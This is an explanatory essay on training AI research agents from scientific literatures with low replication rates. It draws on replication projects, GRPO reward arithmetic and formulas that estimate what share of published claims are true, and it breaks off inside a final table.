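# Training AI research agents on scientific literatures that are often wrong

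## How research agents learn from published findings

An AI research agent is a system that reads papers, forms hypotheses, runs analyses or experiments and reports results. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Other software lets the model search databases, run code and keep notes. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call a system an agent only if it, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of the work.

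Two systems from 2026 show the range. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent for biomedical research. A scientist types in a question and can attach data. The agent then works in rounds, ten by default. In each round it reviews its earlier findings, runs new analyses, searches PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), reads the abstracts it finds and writes the updated findings to a file, which it later uses to write a report. A run usually costs less than $10. In an analysis of blood samples from 325 people, the agent identified the same protein that human analysts had identified as the best single marker of amyloid, the substance that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease. In early runs, it also read empty spreadsheet cells as zeros and so counted people with no brain scan on file as free of amyloid, until the researchers told it how to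 handle missing data.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a team of Gemini-based agents that search the literature, propose and criticise hypotheses, and rank them in a tournament. Laboratory scientists then test the top-ranked hypotheses. The researchers asked the system for compounds that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, and experts chose three of its suggestions for testing. One of them, KIRA6, suppressed the most sensitive line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the dose needed in non-cancerous cells, but two other leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the non-cancerous cells did. The other two compounds had little effect.

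### Three routes from papers to agents

Published findings reach an agent as text in its training data, as papers it retrieves while it works, and as rewards that a trainer computes from papers.

Research agents first learn from published findings when their underlying language models are trained on text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, states that academic PDFs supply 805 billion of the roughly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main training mix, or 13.6%, from about 84 million documents. In this stage, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each next token in the text slightly more probable. It does this whether a sentence reports a true finding or a false one. Other text, such as a retraction notice or a later failed replication, may correct a false finding, but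 only if somebody wrote it and it ended up in the mix.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. The agent searches for abstracts or papers and adds their text to the model's input, where it influences the answer to the current question. Its advantages are that the papers can be newer than the model and a user can look up what the agent cited. But as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, retrieval changes which existing information a model can access without adding to that information. No search can find a failed experiment that was never published. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, Co-Scientist, depends on open-access papers, has no systematic access to negative results, and risks passing on findings that are wrong or irreproducible.

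Agents also use the literature to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes machine-learning research from idea to finished manuscript. The system checks its ideas against the Semantic Scholar database and discards those too close to existing work. This is sensible if the aim is novelty, but applied strictly, the rule would exclude every replication, because a replication deliberately repeats published work.

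Rewards are the newest of the three routes and the least visible from outside. A trainer hides a result from a paper, sets the agent a task that ought to lead to it, and scores the agent partly or wholly by how close it comes. The published result therefore helps determine which behaviour the training strengthens. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday this way, using a grading model that was given the original figure from the source paper. Ding and colleagues observe that developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data, but no specification of the reward that outsiders could rerun.

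### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Training by reward is called reinforcement learning, and the verifier is whatever assigns the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives two examples: a set of tests that a piece of code must pass and a check on a multiple-choice answer. A verifier can also be another language model that grades, or an experiment. Below, "answer key" means a result taken from a paper and used to mark an agent's answer right or wrong.

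In its common form the procedure runs like this:

1. The trainer gives the model a question, and the model writes several answers to it, say eight. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The verifier scores each answer. In the simplest case an answer that matches the key gets 1 and any other answer gets 0.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the group.
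4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, and moves on to the next question.

The usual algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, give the comparison in step 3 as a formula. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of answer *i* is

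A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of the eight answers match the key, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

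Training gives the model only a score, with no explanation of why an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi note that, as a result, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### An invented study and its numbers

A paper's result can be wrong even if nobody cheated. For example, suppose a team reports that a training programme raises pupils' test scores. The team randomly assigned 38 of 76 pupils to the programme, compared the two groups' scores afterwards and found r = 0.25, p = 0.03. The illustrative calculations below apply standard formulas to this invented study.

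The r is the effect size, which measures how large the reported relationship is. Here it is the correlation between being in the programme and scoring well, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. An r of 0.25 means that pupils in the programme scored about half a standard deviation higher, and that the programme accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. This value is realistic. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that in SCORE, a large project that tested published findings in the social and behavioural sciences, the typical r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

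A p-value of 0.03 means that if the programme had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in 3% of such studies. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The probability that the finding is true depends on how many ineffective programmes people test for each effective one. The p-value doesn't include that information, so a value of 0.03 doesn't mean the finding has a 97% chance of being true.

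A statistically significant effect can be tiny, and agents overlook this as people do. When OpenScientist analysed data from brain cells, it included a gene called TMEM175 in its final explanation because the change in the gene's activity was statistically significant, even though activity fell by only about 1%. Roberts and colleagues also report that the system failed to correct for the number of tests it ran across rounds. Ten independent tests of effects that do not exist have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

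Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 76 pupils, the invented study had 59% power if the true r is 0.25, and 14% if it is 0.10. To detect an r of 0.10 with the 80% power that researchers usually aim for, the team would have needed about 780 pupils. In a study of 76 pupils, an observed r must be at least about 0.23 to reach significance, so if the true r is 0.10, every significant result in the right direction overstates it at least twofold.

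Positive results reach print more often than null results (those that show no clear effect), a tendency called the publication filter. If a hundred teams each tested a programme of this kind on 76 pupils, and the true r was 0.10 every time, about 14 would find a significant improvement. If only those 14 published, a reader of the journals would see 14 successes, no failures and an average r of about 0.28, even though nobody had fabricated anything. If the programmes had no effect, two or three of the hundred teams would still find a significant improvement, and their papers would look much like papers on programmes that work.

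### Three ways to check a finding

Researchers can check the invented study in three ways, but people have long used the terms for them interchangeably, which causes confusion. The definitions here follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The centre admits that it added to the confusion, because some of its well-known "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data and were therefore replications.

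A study is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. When a second team runs the original calculation on the file with the 76 pupils' scores and again gets r = 0.25 and p = 0.03, that rules out a typing error in the paper or a fault in the code that the new run would have exposed, but it doesn't show whether chance put the more able pupils into the programme.

Robustness is whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. Five analysts now each analyze the file in their own way. Three get an r between 0.19 and 0.26. A fourth adjusts for the pupils' scores from the year before and gets 0.12, and the fifth leaves out two pupils with extraordinary gains and gets 0.07. All five analyses are defensible, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the analyst's choices.

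A finding is replicable if testing the same question on new data gives a similar result. A new team enrols 1,050 pupils in other schools, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a correlation as small as r = 0.10. It finds r = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The usual criterion for replication is a significant result in the same direction, so the original study has failed to replicate.

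The same paper can therefore be perfectly reproducible, partly robust and not replicable. Even the failed replication leaves some doubt, since the new schools may differ from the old one, or the programme may have a very small benefit. When assessing a whole field, researchers therefore need to distinguish the replication rate from the truth share. The replication rate is the share of tested findings that replicated by a stated criterion, and the truth share is the share of published positive claims that are true. Researchers can measure the replication rate directly but have to infer the truth share, because underpowered replications miss real effects and others confirm false effects by chance. The Center for Open Science similarly cautions that it uses "credible" to mean worth taking seriously, not "true".

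### What a paper reported and what is true

Suppose an agent is trained on the invented study. The abstract is in its training text and also comes up when the agent searches for ways to raise test scores. A trainer who needs questions with known answers has used the study to write the question "Does the programme raise test scores?", with "yes" as the answer in the key.

The ground truth, meaning the fact about the world that ought to decide whether an answer is right, differs from the answer key. Going by the replication, it is "little or not at all". Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which six are "yes" and two are "probably little or not at all". The formula above gives each "yes" an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two better answers −1.73. The verifier compared the answers with the key correctly, but the training has made the better answer rarer, and it will do so again whenever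 the question returns. An agent that checks its answer against what it recalls or retrieves won't find the error, because both agree with the key and all three come from the same 76 pupils.

The answer key would have been right if the question had been what the study reported. That is useful for an agent to know, and a trainer can reward it without harm. The harm comes from using the same answer for the question about the programme. How much harm this does depends on how often the two answers differ, and with 49% of the 164 papers in SCORE's replications holding up, such differences can't be dismissed as rare. It also depends on the pattern of the errors. Random errors in the keys would go in both directions, whereas the publication filter produces too many "yes" answers and effects that are too large.

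Someone training such an agent, or judging how others trained one, can start by estimating how much of the relevant literature is true. They can then work out how that literature affects a model trained on its text, how often answer keys taken from it are wrong, and how the wrong answers affect reinforcement learning. Next, they can choose a better verifier, such as a forecast of whether each finding will replicate, a new analysis of the original data, or fresh evidence from experiments, code and proofs. These differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish. The last step is to test whether the trained agent can tell a strong finding from a weak one.

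## Estimating how much of a field's literature is true

Estimating how much of a literature is true starts with a replication rate. Four projects, two in the social sciences and two in laboratory biology, provide the most useful evidence for someone training an AI research agent.

### How the projects chose and repeated studies

The largest of them is SCORE. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for it, and the Center for Open Science counts 865 researchers who took part. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report its replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They drew papers at random from those published in 54 well-known journals between 2009 and 2018, and took at least one claim of a positive result from each. Later selection was less random, because every replication needed a team with the right skills, equipment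 and budget. Teams started on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology made up a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the finished ones.

The teams collected new data for 98 of the 164 papers and found existing data that the original researchers hadn't used for the other 66. Reviewers examined each plan in advance, and the samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size the original paper reported.

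Of the 164 papers, 80.8 (49.3%) replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the original direction. The count is fractional because some papers supplied several claims; a paper with three successes out of four counts as 0.75. Counting each of the 274 claims separately gives 151 successes, or 55.1%. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10, so the typical relationship accounts for about 1% of the variation in the outcome, rather than the 6% the original papers suggested. Tim Parker, a biologist who had no part in SCORE, said the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies (Zimmer 2026, *New York Times*).

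The best known of those earlier studies, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, usually the last experiment in each article. Ninety-seven of the originals had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have replicated, but 35 did.

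Cancer biology experiments proved much harder to repeat. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to redo 193 experiments from 53 high-profile papers and finished 50 experiments from 23 of them. Rodgers and Collings (2021) explain in *What have we learned?* that none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to write a protocol. For 32% of them, the original authors didn't reply or were no help. Two-thirds of the protocols that reached a laboratory needed changes before the experiment would work.

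Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, analysed the experiments that the team completed. Of the 97 positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction, compared with the 87% expected from the experiments' statistical power. By a majority of five criteria, 12 of 15 null effects (80%) replicated, compared with 39 of the 97 positive effects (40%).

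The papers in that project were famous. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead began with a random sample of life-science articles from Brazil, published between 1998 and 2017. It picked experiments that used a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents, all common techniques. It planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments. Laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, and a committee that didn't know the results accepted 90 of them as valid, covering 45 experiments. When the coordinators pooled the replications of each experiment, 9 of the 45 gave a significant result in the original direction.

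| Project | What the researchers repeated | Replicated: significant, same direction (95% interval) | Typical effect, original → replication | Range across yes-or-no criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers, social and behavioural sciences | 49% (44–55%) | median r 0.25 → 0.10 | 29–75% (13 criteria) |
| Psychology (2015) | 97 positive results from three journals | 36% (27–46%) | mean r 0.40 → 0.20 | 36–68% (4 criteria) |
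| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 positive effects from high-profile papers | 43% (25–62%) | median standardised difference 2.96 → 0.43 | 18–62% (5 criteria) |
| Brazilian laboratory biology (2026) | 45 experiments using three techniques | 20% (11–34%, rough calculation) | median relative difference 80% → 8% | 20–44% (5 criteria) |

The drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they could confirm only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising studies they had tried to repeat. These older figures are still cited, but Errington and colleagues note that the companies released very little about which studies failed or how they repeated them. A trainer therefore can't tell what the percentages measure and should leave them out of any estimate.

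### How the definition of success changes the rate

The last column of the table matters as much as the headline rates. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 yes-or-no criteria to the same set of replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling each original study with its replication and checking whether the combined effect is significant, which counts the original, already significant result as evidence for itself. The lowest comes from requiring that the original effect size lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. A real effect can fail that test if it is only half as large as the original paper reported.

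The same pair of results can pass one criterion for replication and fail others. The invented training programme, with r = 0.25 among the first 76 pupils and r = 0.04 among the later 1,050, failed to replicate by the usual criterion. It also fails the strict one, since 0.25 lies far outside the replication's interval of −0.02 to 0.10. Pooling both studies gives r = 0.05 and p = 0.07, which is another failure. But some researchers instead check whether the replication's result lies inside the original study's interval. The original study was so small that its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.45, which just includes 0.04, so by this criterion the finding has replicated. Errington and colleagues note the similar irony that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it.

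The choice of criterion should depend on what the trainer wants to take from the papers. The significance criterion is close to right if an agent only has to state whether an effect exists and in which direction. If the agent has to give the size of the effect, the strict criterion is closer, and fewer than a third of SCORE's papers and 17 of the 97 positive effects in cancer biology meet it.

The field is unlikely to settle on one definition of replicability soon. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, cite a review that found 50 ways of measuring it and no consensus among them. They argue that most of these methods only compare two estimates, when what matters is the effect that both studies were trying to measure. In their worked example, one pair of studies has a precise study that finds a clear effect and a noisy one that finds roughly none, while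 a second pair has two noisy studies that agree with each other. Comparing only the studies within each pair could suggest that the first pair fails to replicate and the second succeeds. Yet the probability that the underlying effect exceeds a chosen minimum is almost the same, 81% for the first pair and 80% for the second. They recommend reporting this kind of probability, which is also easier for a trainer to use than a verdict of success or failure.

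Researchers disagree about whether a replication rate of about half is bad news. Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* (2026), points out that there is no agreed target and that early, exploratory research ought to produce many false starts. Across six forecasting studies, people expected a rate only about 13 percentage points above the one researchers then observed. These points are a reasonable objection to talk of a crisis, but they make little difference to a trainer, who needs to know the actual rate.

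### Differences between the social sciences

SCORE provides little evidence that some disciplines are clearly more reliable than others, so it gives a trainer little reason to trust papers according to the journal they came from. The table lists SCORE's six disciplines, with rough intervals that treat each paper as an independent trial. The last column shows each rate adjusted towards the overall mean, using a method explained below.

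| Discipline | Papers replicated | Rate | Rough 95% interval | Median r, original → replication | Rate pulled towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63% | 37–83% | 0.15 → 0.11 | 54% |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52% | 29–74% | 0.16 → 0.05 | 50% |
| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51% | 30–72% | 0.10 → 0.03 | 50% |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49% | 37–61% | 0.29 → 0.11 | 49% |
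| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47% | 32–63% | 0.24 → 0.10 | 48% |
| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 43% | 25–62% | 0.28 → 0.13 | 46% |

Education and economics are 20 points apart, but their intervals mostly overlap. Tyner and colleagues tested whether the six rates differ and got P = 0.76. If all six disciplines had the same true rate, chance would spread the observed rates at least this far apart in about three out of four projects like this one. When they counted by claim, the rates ran from 45.5% to 71.4%, and the difference was still not significant (P = 0.13).

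This doesn't prove that the disciplines are equally reliable, because differences of ten points could easily have gone undetected. Researchers would need about 390 papers from each field to tell a true rate of 45% from one of 55% with the usual 80% power, and SCORE had 13 from education.

A trainer still has to put some number on education, and 63% is a poor choice. The highest of six rates from small samples has probably had some luck, for the same reason that the significant results of small studies overstate their effects. The remedy is to mix each field's own result with the common mean, giving the mean more weight where the field's sample is small:

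adjusted rate = (successes + *k* × common mean) / (papers + *k*)

Using the constant *k* is like adding *k* papers to each field, with those papers replicating at the average rate. A standard approximation is *k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1, where *m* is the mean of the true rates across fields and *s* is their standard deviation. If *s* is 10 percentage points, *k* is about 24, and the estimate falls from 63% to 54% for education and rises from 43% to 46% for economics. If *s* is 5 points, *k* is about 99, and the estimates become 51% and 48% respectively. Psychology's estimate barely changes in either case, partly because the field has 58 papers and partly because it was already near the mean.

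This reasoning can be checked in economics, where a project published in 2016 repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading journals and 61% replicated by the significance criterion. Economics ranks last of the six disciplines on SCORE's figure of 43%, but would rank above psychology on the 2016 figure. Across both projects, about 21 of 42 replicated, or 50%. The samples differ in kind, since SCORE's economics papers include finance and much work on existing data, but the gap between 61% and 43% is about what one should expect from two samples of this size. Alongi and colleagues note that even the 2016 project's rate ranged from 61.1% to 83.3%, depending on which of four criteria the replicators used.

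Larger differences appear within disciplines. In the 2015 project, 21 of 42 findings in cognitive psychology replicated, against 14 of 55 in social psychology, though effect sizes shrank by similar amounts in both. The Open Science Collaboration attributes part of the gap to weaker original effects in social psychology and part to study design. Cognitive psychologists more often test every participant under every condition, which removes differences between people from the comparison and gives more statistical power with fewer participants. Simple effects also replicated more often (23 of 49) than interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another (8 of 37). A trainer sorting papers by reliability would therefore do better to look at the design and the strength of the evidence than at the discipline.

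### Biology, computing and mathematics

Even for a more distant field such as cancer biology, it is unclear whether the replication rate differs from SCORE's 49%, because the 43% estimate has an interval of 25% to 62%. The Brazilian rate of 20% does look lower. Some of the shortfall arose because measurements varied more in the replicating laboratories than in the published papers, which gave many replications less power than planned. Among the 35 experiments that reached at least 80% power, 26% replicated (rough interval 14% to 42%), which is still below SCORE's rate.

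The comparison has other weaknesses. The Brazilian coordinators took the first significant comparison in each article, which was sometimes a preliminary experiment or a low dose, so a failed replication often doesn't contradict the paper's main conclusion. Living material also behaves differently from one laboratory to the next. Replications of the same experiment disagreed with each other, although less than they disagreed with the original. Some replications may therefore have failed because the original result depends on a particular stock of cells or animals, a problem that is less likely in a survey of people's opinions.

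Effect sizes are just as easy to misread. Effects shrank considerably more in the cancer biology replications than in SCORE, although the reported declines are similar. The median effect in the cancer replications was 85% smaller than in the originals, and Tyner and colleagues report an 82% reduction for SCORE. The SCORE figure refers to shared variance, the square of r, and squaring makes any decline look steeper. When r is converted to the kind of measure used in cancer biology, the difference between two equal-sized groups in standard deviations, a fall from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10 is a decline of about 61%.

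Replication rates also vary within cancer biology. Only 12% of positive effects from animal experiments replicated by the significance criterion, compared with 54% of those from other experiments, mostly on cells, a larger gap than any between SCORE's disciplines. Effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups (84% and 78%), but the animal effects were smaller to start with, so fewer remained large enough to reach significance. Errington and colleagues don't conclude from this gap that animal research is less reliable.

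A comparison from genetics suggests how much a field's standards of evidence could affect the share of its findings that are true. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) compares two ways of looking for genes that influence a trait. In the older method, researchers picked a plausible "candidate" gene and tested it at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. In a genome-wide study, they test around a million variants at once and accept only results with p below 0.00000005. Pollanen assumes that 2% of the candidate genes had a real effect and that the studies had 50% power, and calculates that 17% of the significant findings were true. For genome-wide studies, assuming that one variant in 100,000 has an effect and that power is 80%, the figure is 99.4%. These figures are calculated from assumed inputs and have not been checked against replications. Still, both literatures belong to the same science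 and would appear together in a training set.

None of the replication projects above sampled computing or mathematics, and it isn't obvious what a replication rate would mean in those fields. A machine-learning paper typically reports that one program outscored another on a fixed test. If a second team reruns the code on the same test and gets the same scores, the result is reproducible, but the advantage may still disappear on a different test. Only trying a different test resembles a replication. Theorems don't rest on samples, so they have no sampling error. A proof is either valid or not, and rechecking it, by hand or by computer, doesn't involve collecting new data. The share of published proofs that contain an error is worth knowing, but it isn't a replication rate and can't be usefully compared with SCORE's 49%. Gustav Nilsonne, a co-author of the SCORE paper, hopes for systematic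 replication attempts in more fields, according to Karolinska Institutet (2026). Until researchers make them, a trainer has no good reason to apply the social-science figure to computing.

### From the replication rate to the truth share

A short formula converts a field's replication rate into an estimate of the share of its claims that are true. It adjusts for true claims that fail to replicate and false claims that replicate by chance.

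Let *t* be the truth share, and suppose for now that a false claim is one where there is no effect at all. A replication of a true claim succeeds with a probability equal to its power. A replication of a false claim gives a significant result 5% of the time, and half of those results point in the original direction, so it succeeds with a probability of 0.025. The expected replication rate *R* is then

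*R* = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.025

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*R* − 0.025) / (power − 0.025).

With SCORE's *R* of 0.493 and a power of 0.9, *t* is 0.468 / 0.875, or about 0.53. With a power of 0.7, it is 0.468 / 0.675, or about 0.69. Pollanen derives the same relation, calling it the Replication Bridge, but uses 0.05 instead of 0.025, which makes little difference. For the 2015 psychology project, with *R* at 0.36 and an assumed power of 0.75, Pollanen's version gives 0.44 and the one here gives 0.46.

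The power matters far more, and the median of 99.6% for SCORE's replications is the wrong figure to use because it is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported. Most true effects are smaller. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022) gives three reasons why real power falls below planned power even when everyone is honest and every study gets published. Replicators count only the originals that reached significance, and those overstate their effects on average. Power also doesn't change linearly with effect size, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. Finally, a few originals have the wrong sign by chance, and an accurate replication of one of these will almost certainly fail.

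In Vu's worked example, the true effect is 2.5 standard errors. Original studies that reach significance report an effect of 2.99 standard errors on average, and replications planned for 90% power succeed 77% of the time. Vu then fitted a model to the original studies in two of the projects, without using the replication results. The replicators in both projects had planned for 92% power. For laboratory economics, the model predicted a replication rate of 60%, and the replicators found 61%. For psychology, it predicted 54%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the planned 92% and the actual 36%. The rest of the gap would have other causes, such as researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one.

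A rough calculation for SCORE points the same way. Its median replication had a sample of 545. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has 65% power; if it is 0.125, half the original median, the power is 83%. The claims that are true probably have effects somewhat above 0.10, since the false claims pull the median down. A range from 0.7 to 0.9 is therefore reasonable, and it yields these illustrative truth shares:

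| Findings | Replication rate | Truth share at power 0.9 | Truth share at power 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory economics (18 studies) | 61% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| SCORE, by claim | 55% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| SCORE, by paper | 49% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Cancer biology, positive effects | 43% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Psychology, 2015 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Brazilian biology, adequately powered experiments | 26% | 0.27 | 0.34 |

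Sampling error widens the ranges further. SCORE's rate by paper could be anywhere from 43.8% to 54.7%, which would put the share of true claims between 0.47 and 0.77. If the replications had a power of 0.5, the formula would imply that nearly every claim is true. Someone defending the original literature can therefore get a high estimate by assuming that the replications had low power, and the only way to check that assumption is to look at the replications' actual sample sizes.

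The reasoning also works forwards, from the way a field does research to the share of its findings that are true. If a proportion π of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, and they call a result significant when p is below α, then

*t* = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

For psychology before 2015, Pollanen assumes π = 0.10, α = 0.05 and a power of 0.35 in the original studies. That gives *t* = 0.44 and, with replications of 75% power, a replication rate of 36%, which is what the Open Science Collaboration found. The match only weakly supports these values, because nobody can observe π and other pairs of values fit about as well. With π = 0.15 and a power of 0.25, for example, the predicted rate is 38%. A more useful result is that if one tested hypothesis in ten is true and the threshold stays at 0.05, the truth share can't rise above 69% however large the samples are, because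 even perfect power doesn't remove the false positives. To improve on that, a field has to tighten its threshold, require replications, or test more plausible ideas.

Neither formula includes the number of unpublished null results. Vu shows that this number has no direct effect on the replication rate, because researchers calculate the rate only from original studies with significant results. In the worked example, the rate stays at 77% whether journals print every null result or none. Pressure to publish can still do harm by tempting researchers to try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A literature could have a respectable replication rate and still be missing most of its null results, so the share of its positive claims that are true doesn't indicate how complete it is.

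### What the truth share leaves out

In the formula, every claim is either true or has no effect behind it. If that were right, and *t* were 0.53, about 1% of SCORE's papers (0.47 × 0.025) would have significant results in the opposite direction. The actual figure is 9.7%, and in cancer biology 7 of the 97 positive effects reversed in this way.

One can extend the model with a third group, claims whose true effect runs opposite to the published one. Solving the two resulting equations for SCORE's figures at a power of 0.9 gives 54% of claims true, 10% reversed and 36% with no effect. At a power of 0.7, the shares are 70%, 13% and 17%. Adding the third group hardly changes the estimated share of true claims, but it implies that for about a tenth of claims, concluding "no effect" would also be wrong. These estimates assume that every reversal reflects an error in the original claim. Some reversals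 may come from real differences between the two settings. If an effect is positive in one group of people and negative in another, neither study is mistaken about its own population.

A yes-or-no truth share also doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count as true. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment (2019)* estimates that about 32% of the significant findings in the 2015 psychology data had the wrong direction, meaning that much larger samples from the same populations would not confirm the reported direction. That leaves about 68% with the right direction, compared with the 38% to 50% that the formula above gives for the same project. The 68% includes effects that have the right sign but were too small for the replication to have had much chance of detecting them, whereas the formula assumes that true effects are large enough to detect 70% or 90% of the time. A trainer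 can use the higher figure for an agent that has to predict directions, but probably shouldn't for one that has to recommend a treatment.

No one can apply the average to a single paper, either. Suppose a field tests equal numbers of two kinds of hypothesis with 80% power: long shots that are true 2% of the time and safer ideas that are true 18% of the time. By Pollanen's formula, 25% of the significant findings about long shots are true, and 78% of those about safer ideas are. The average of the two figures, 51%, describes neither group. It is also lower than the 64% that the formula gives if every hypothesis has the average 10% chance of being true.

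A failed replication doesn't settle whether a particular finding is true either. The new study may have missed the effect by chance, its team may have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on a condition that nobody recognised as important. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and a wrong choice could make a sound finding fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration replicated 100 studies and concluded that it had not established any of the effects as true or false.

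A claim can replicate and still be false, because the second study can repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose parents choose whether to enrol their children in the training programme, and ambitious parents, whose children would have scored higher anyway, enrol them more often. Every replication of that design would find that pupils in the programme do better, even if the programme doesn't raise scores. Larger samples would only make the misleading difference more statistically significant. Pollanen calculates that if one hypothesis in ten is true and this kind of bias persists, the share of significant causal claims that are true falls towards 10% as samples grow, while in randomised experiments it rises towards 69%. SCORE used existing data to test 66 of its 164 papers, and about half of those replicated. Where such a paper draws a causal conclusion without random assignment, 0.53 or 0.69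 estimates how often the reported pattern is real, and the paper's explanation for the pattern may be true less often.

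## What a model comes to believe from a filtered literature

Between about half and 70% of the positive claims in SCORE's papers are probably true, depending on the power of the replications. A reader who knew only that should be roughly that confident in a typical claim from those journals. Whether a language model becomes similarly confident depends on the text it learns from. A model's "belief" in a claim here means the probability it gives when asked how likely the claim is to be true, or how often it answers "yes" when researchers repeatedly ask whether the claim is true.

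### How training text and retrieval shift the answer

If many documents state that a programme raises test scores and few dispute it, a model trained on them becomes more likely to say that it does. Scientific text is lopsided in this way. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran a classifier over the abstracts of 39 million papers. They found that 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no statement that an effect, relationship or difference was absent.

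A model can recall few individual papers. In a memory test for *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers. When the researchers asked for effect sizes, none of its answers came within 0.20 standard deviations of the original value. Training therefore probably gives a model specific beliefs about famous findings and, for other findings, only a general expectation of how similar studies turn out.

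Retrieval supplies the missing detail, but a search can easily return a poor sample of the evidence. Suppose an agent looks up the invented training programme, and the database holds 14 studies with significant results, each of 76 pupils, plus the failed replication with 1,050. The replication has about as many pupils as the other studies combined (1,064), but it is only one of the 15 papers. An agent that reads five of them at random will miss it two-thirds of the time.

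Retrieved text can also override what a model learned in training. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths were true, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. Without added text, the models endorsed 8% to 24% of the myths. The researchers then supplied passages, written by a language model, that argued for each myth and left out all contrary evidence. Endorsement rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 endorsed 4%. These models are old, and the passages were an extreme case, but a search that returns only positive abstracts also gives a model one-sided evidence.

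### What three positive studies are worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that a set of results justifies. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 30%, or odds of 0.43. Three independent studies, each with a power of 0.5, all report a significant effect in the predicted direction. A reader who trusts the papers assumes that a study of a nonexistent effect gives such a result 2.5% of the time. Each study then multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.025 = 20, and the three together by 8,000. The probability rises to 99.97%.

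Another reader suspects that the teams tried several outcomes or analyses and reported whichever one gave a positive result. If that raises the false-positive rate to 30%, each study multiplies the odds by only 1.67, and the probability after all three is 66%. Both readers saw the same papers and did the arithmetic correctly, but they assumed different false-positive rates.

| What the reader assumes | Positive result if true | Positive result if false | Probability after three studies |
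|---|---|---|---|
| Papers report everything | 50% | 2.5% | 99.97% |
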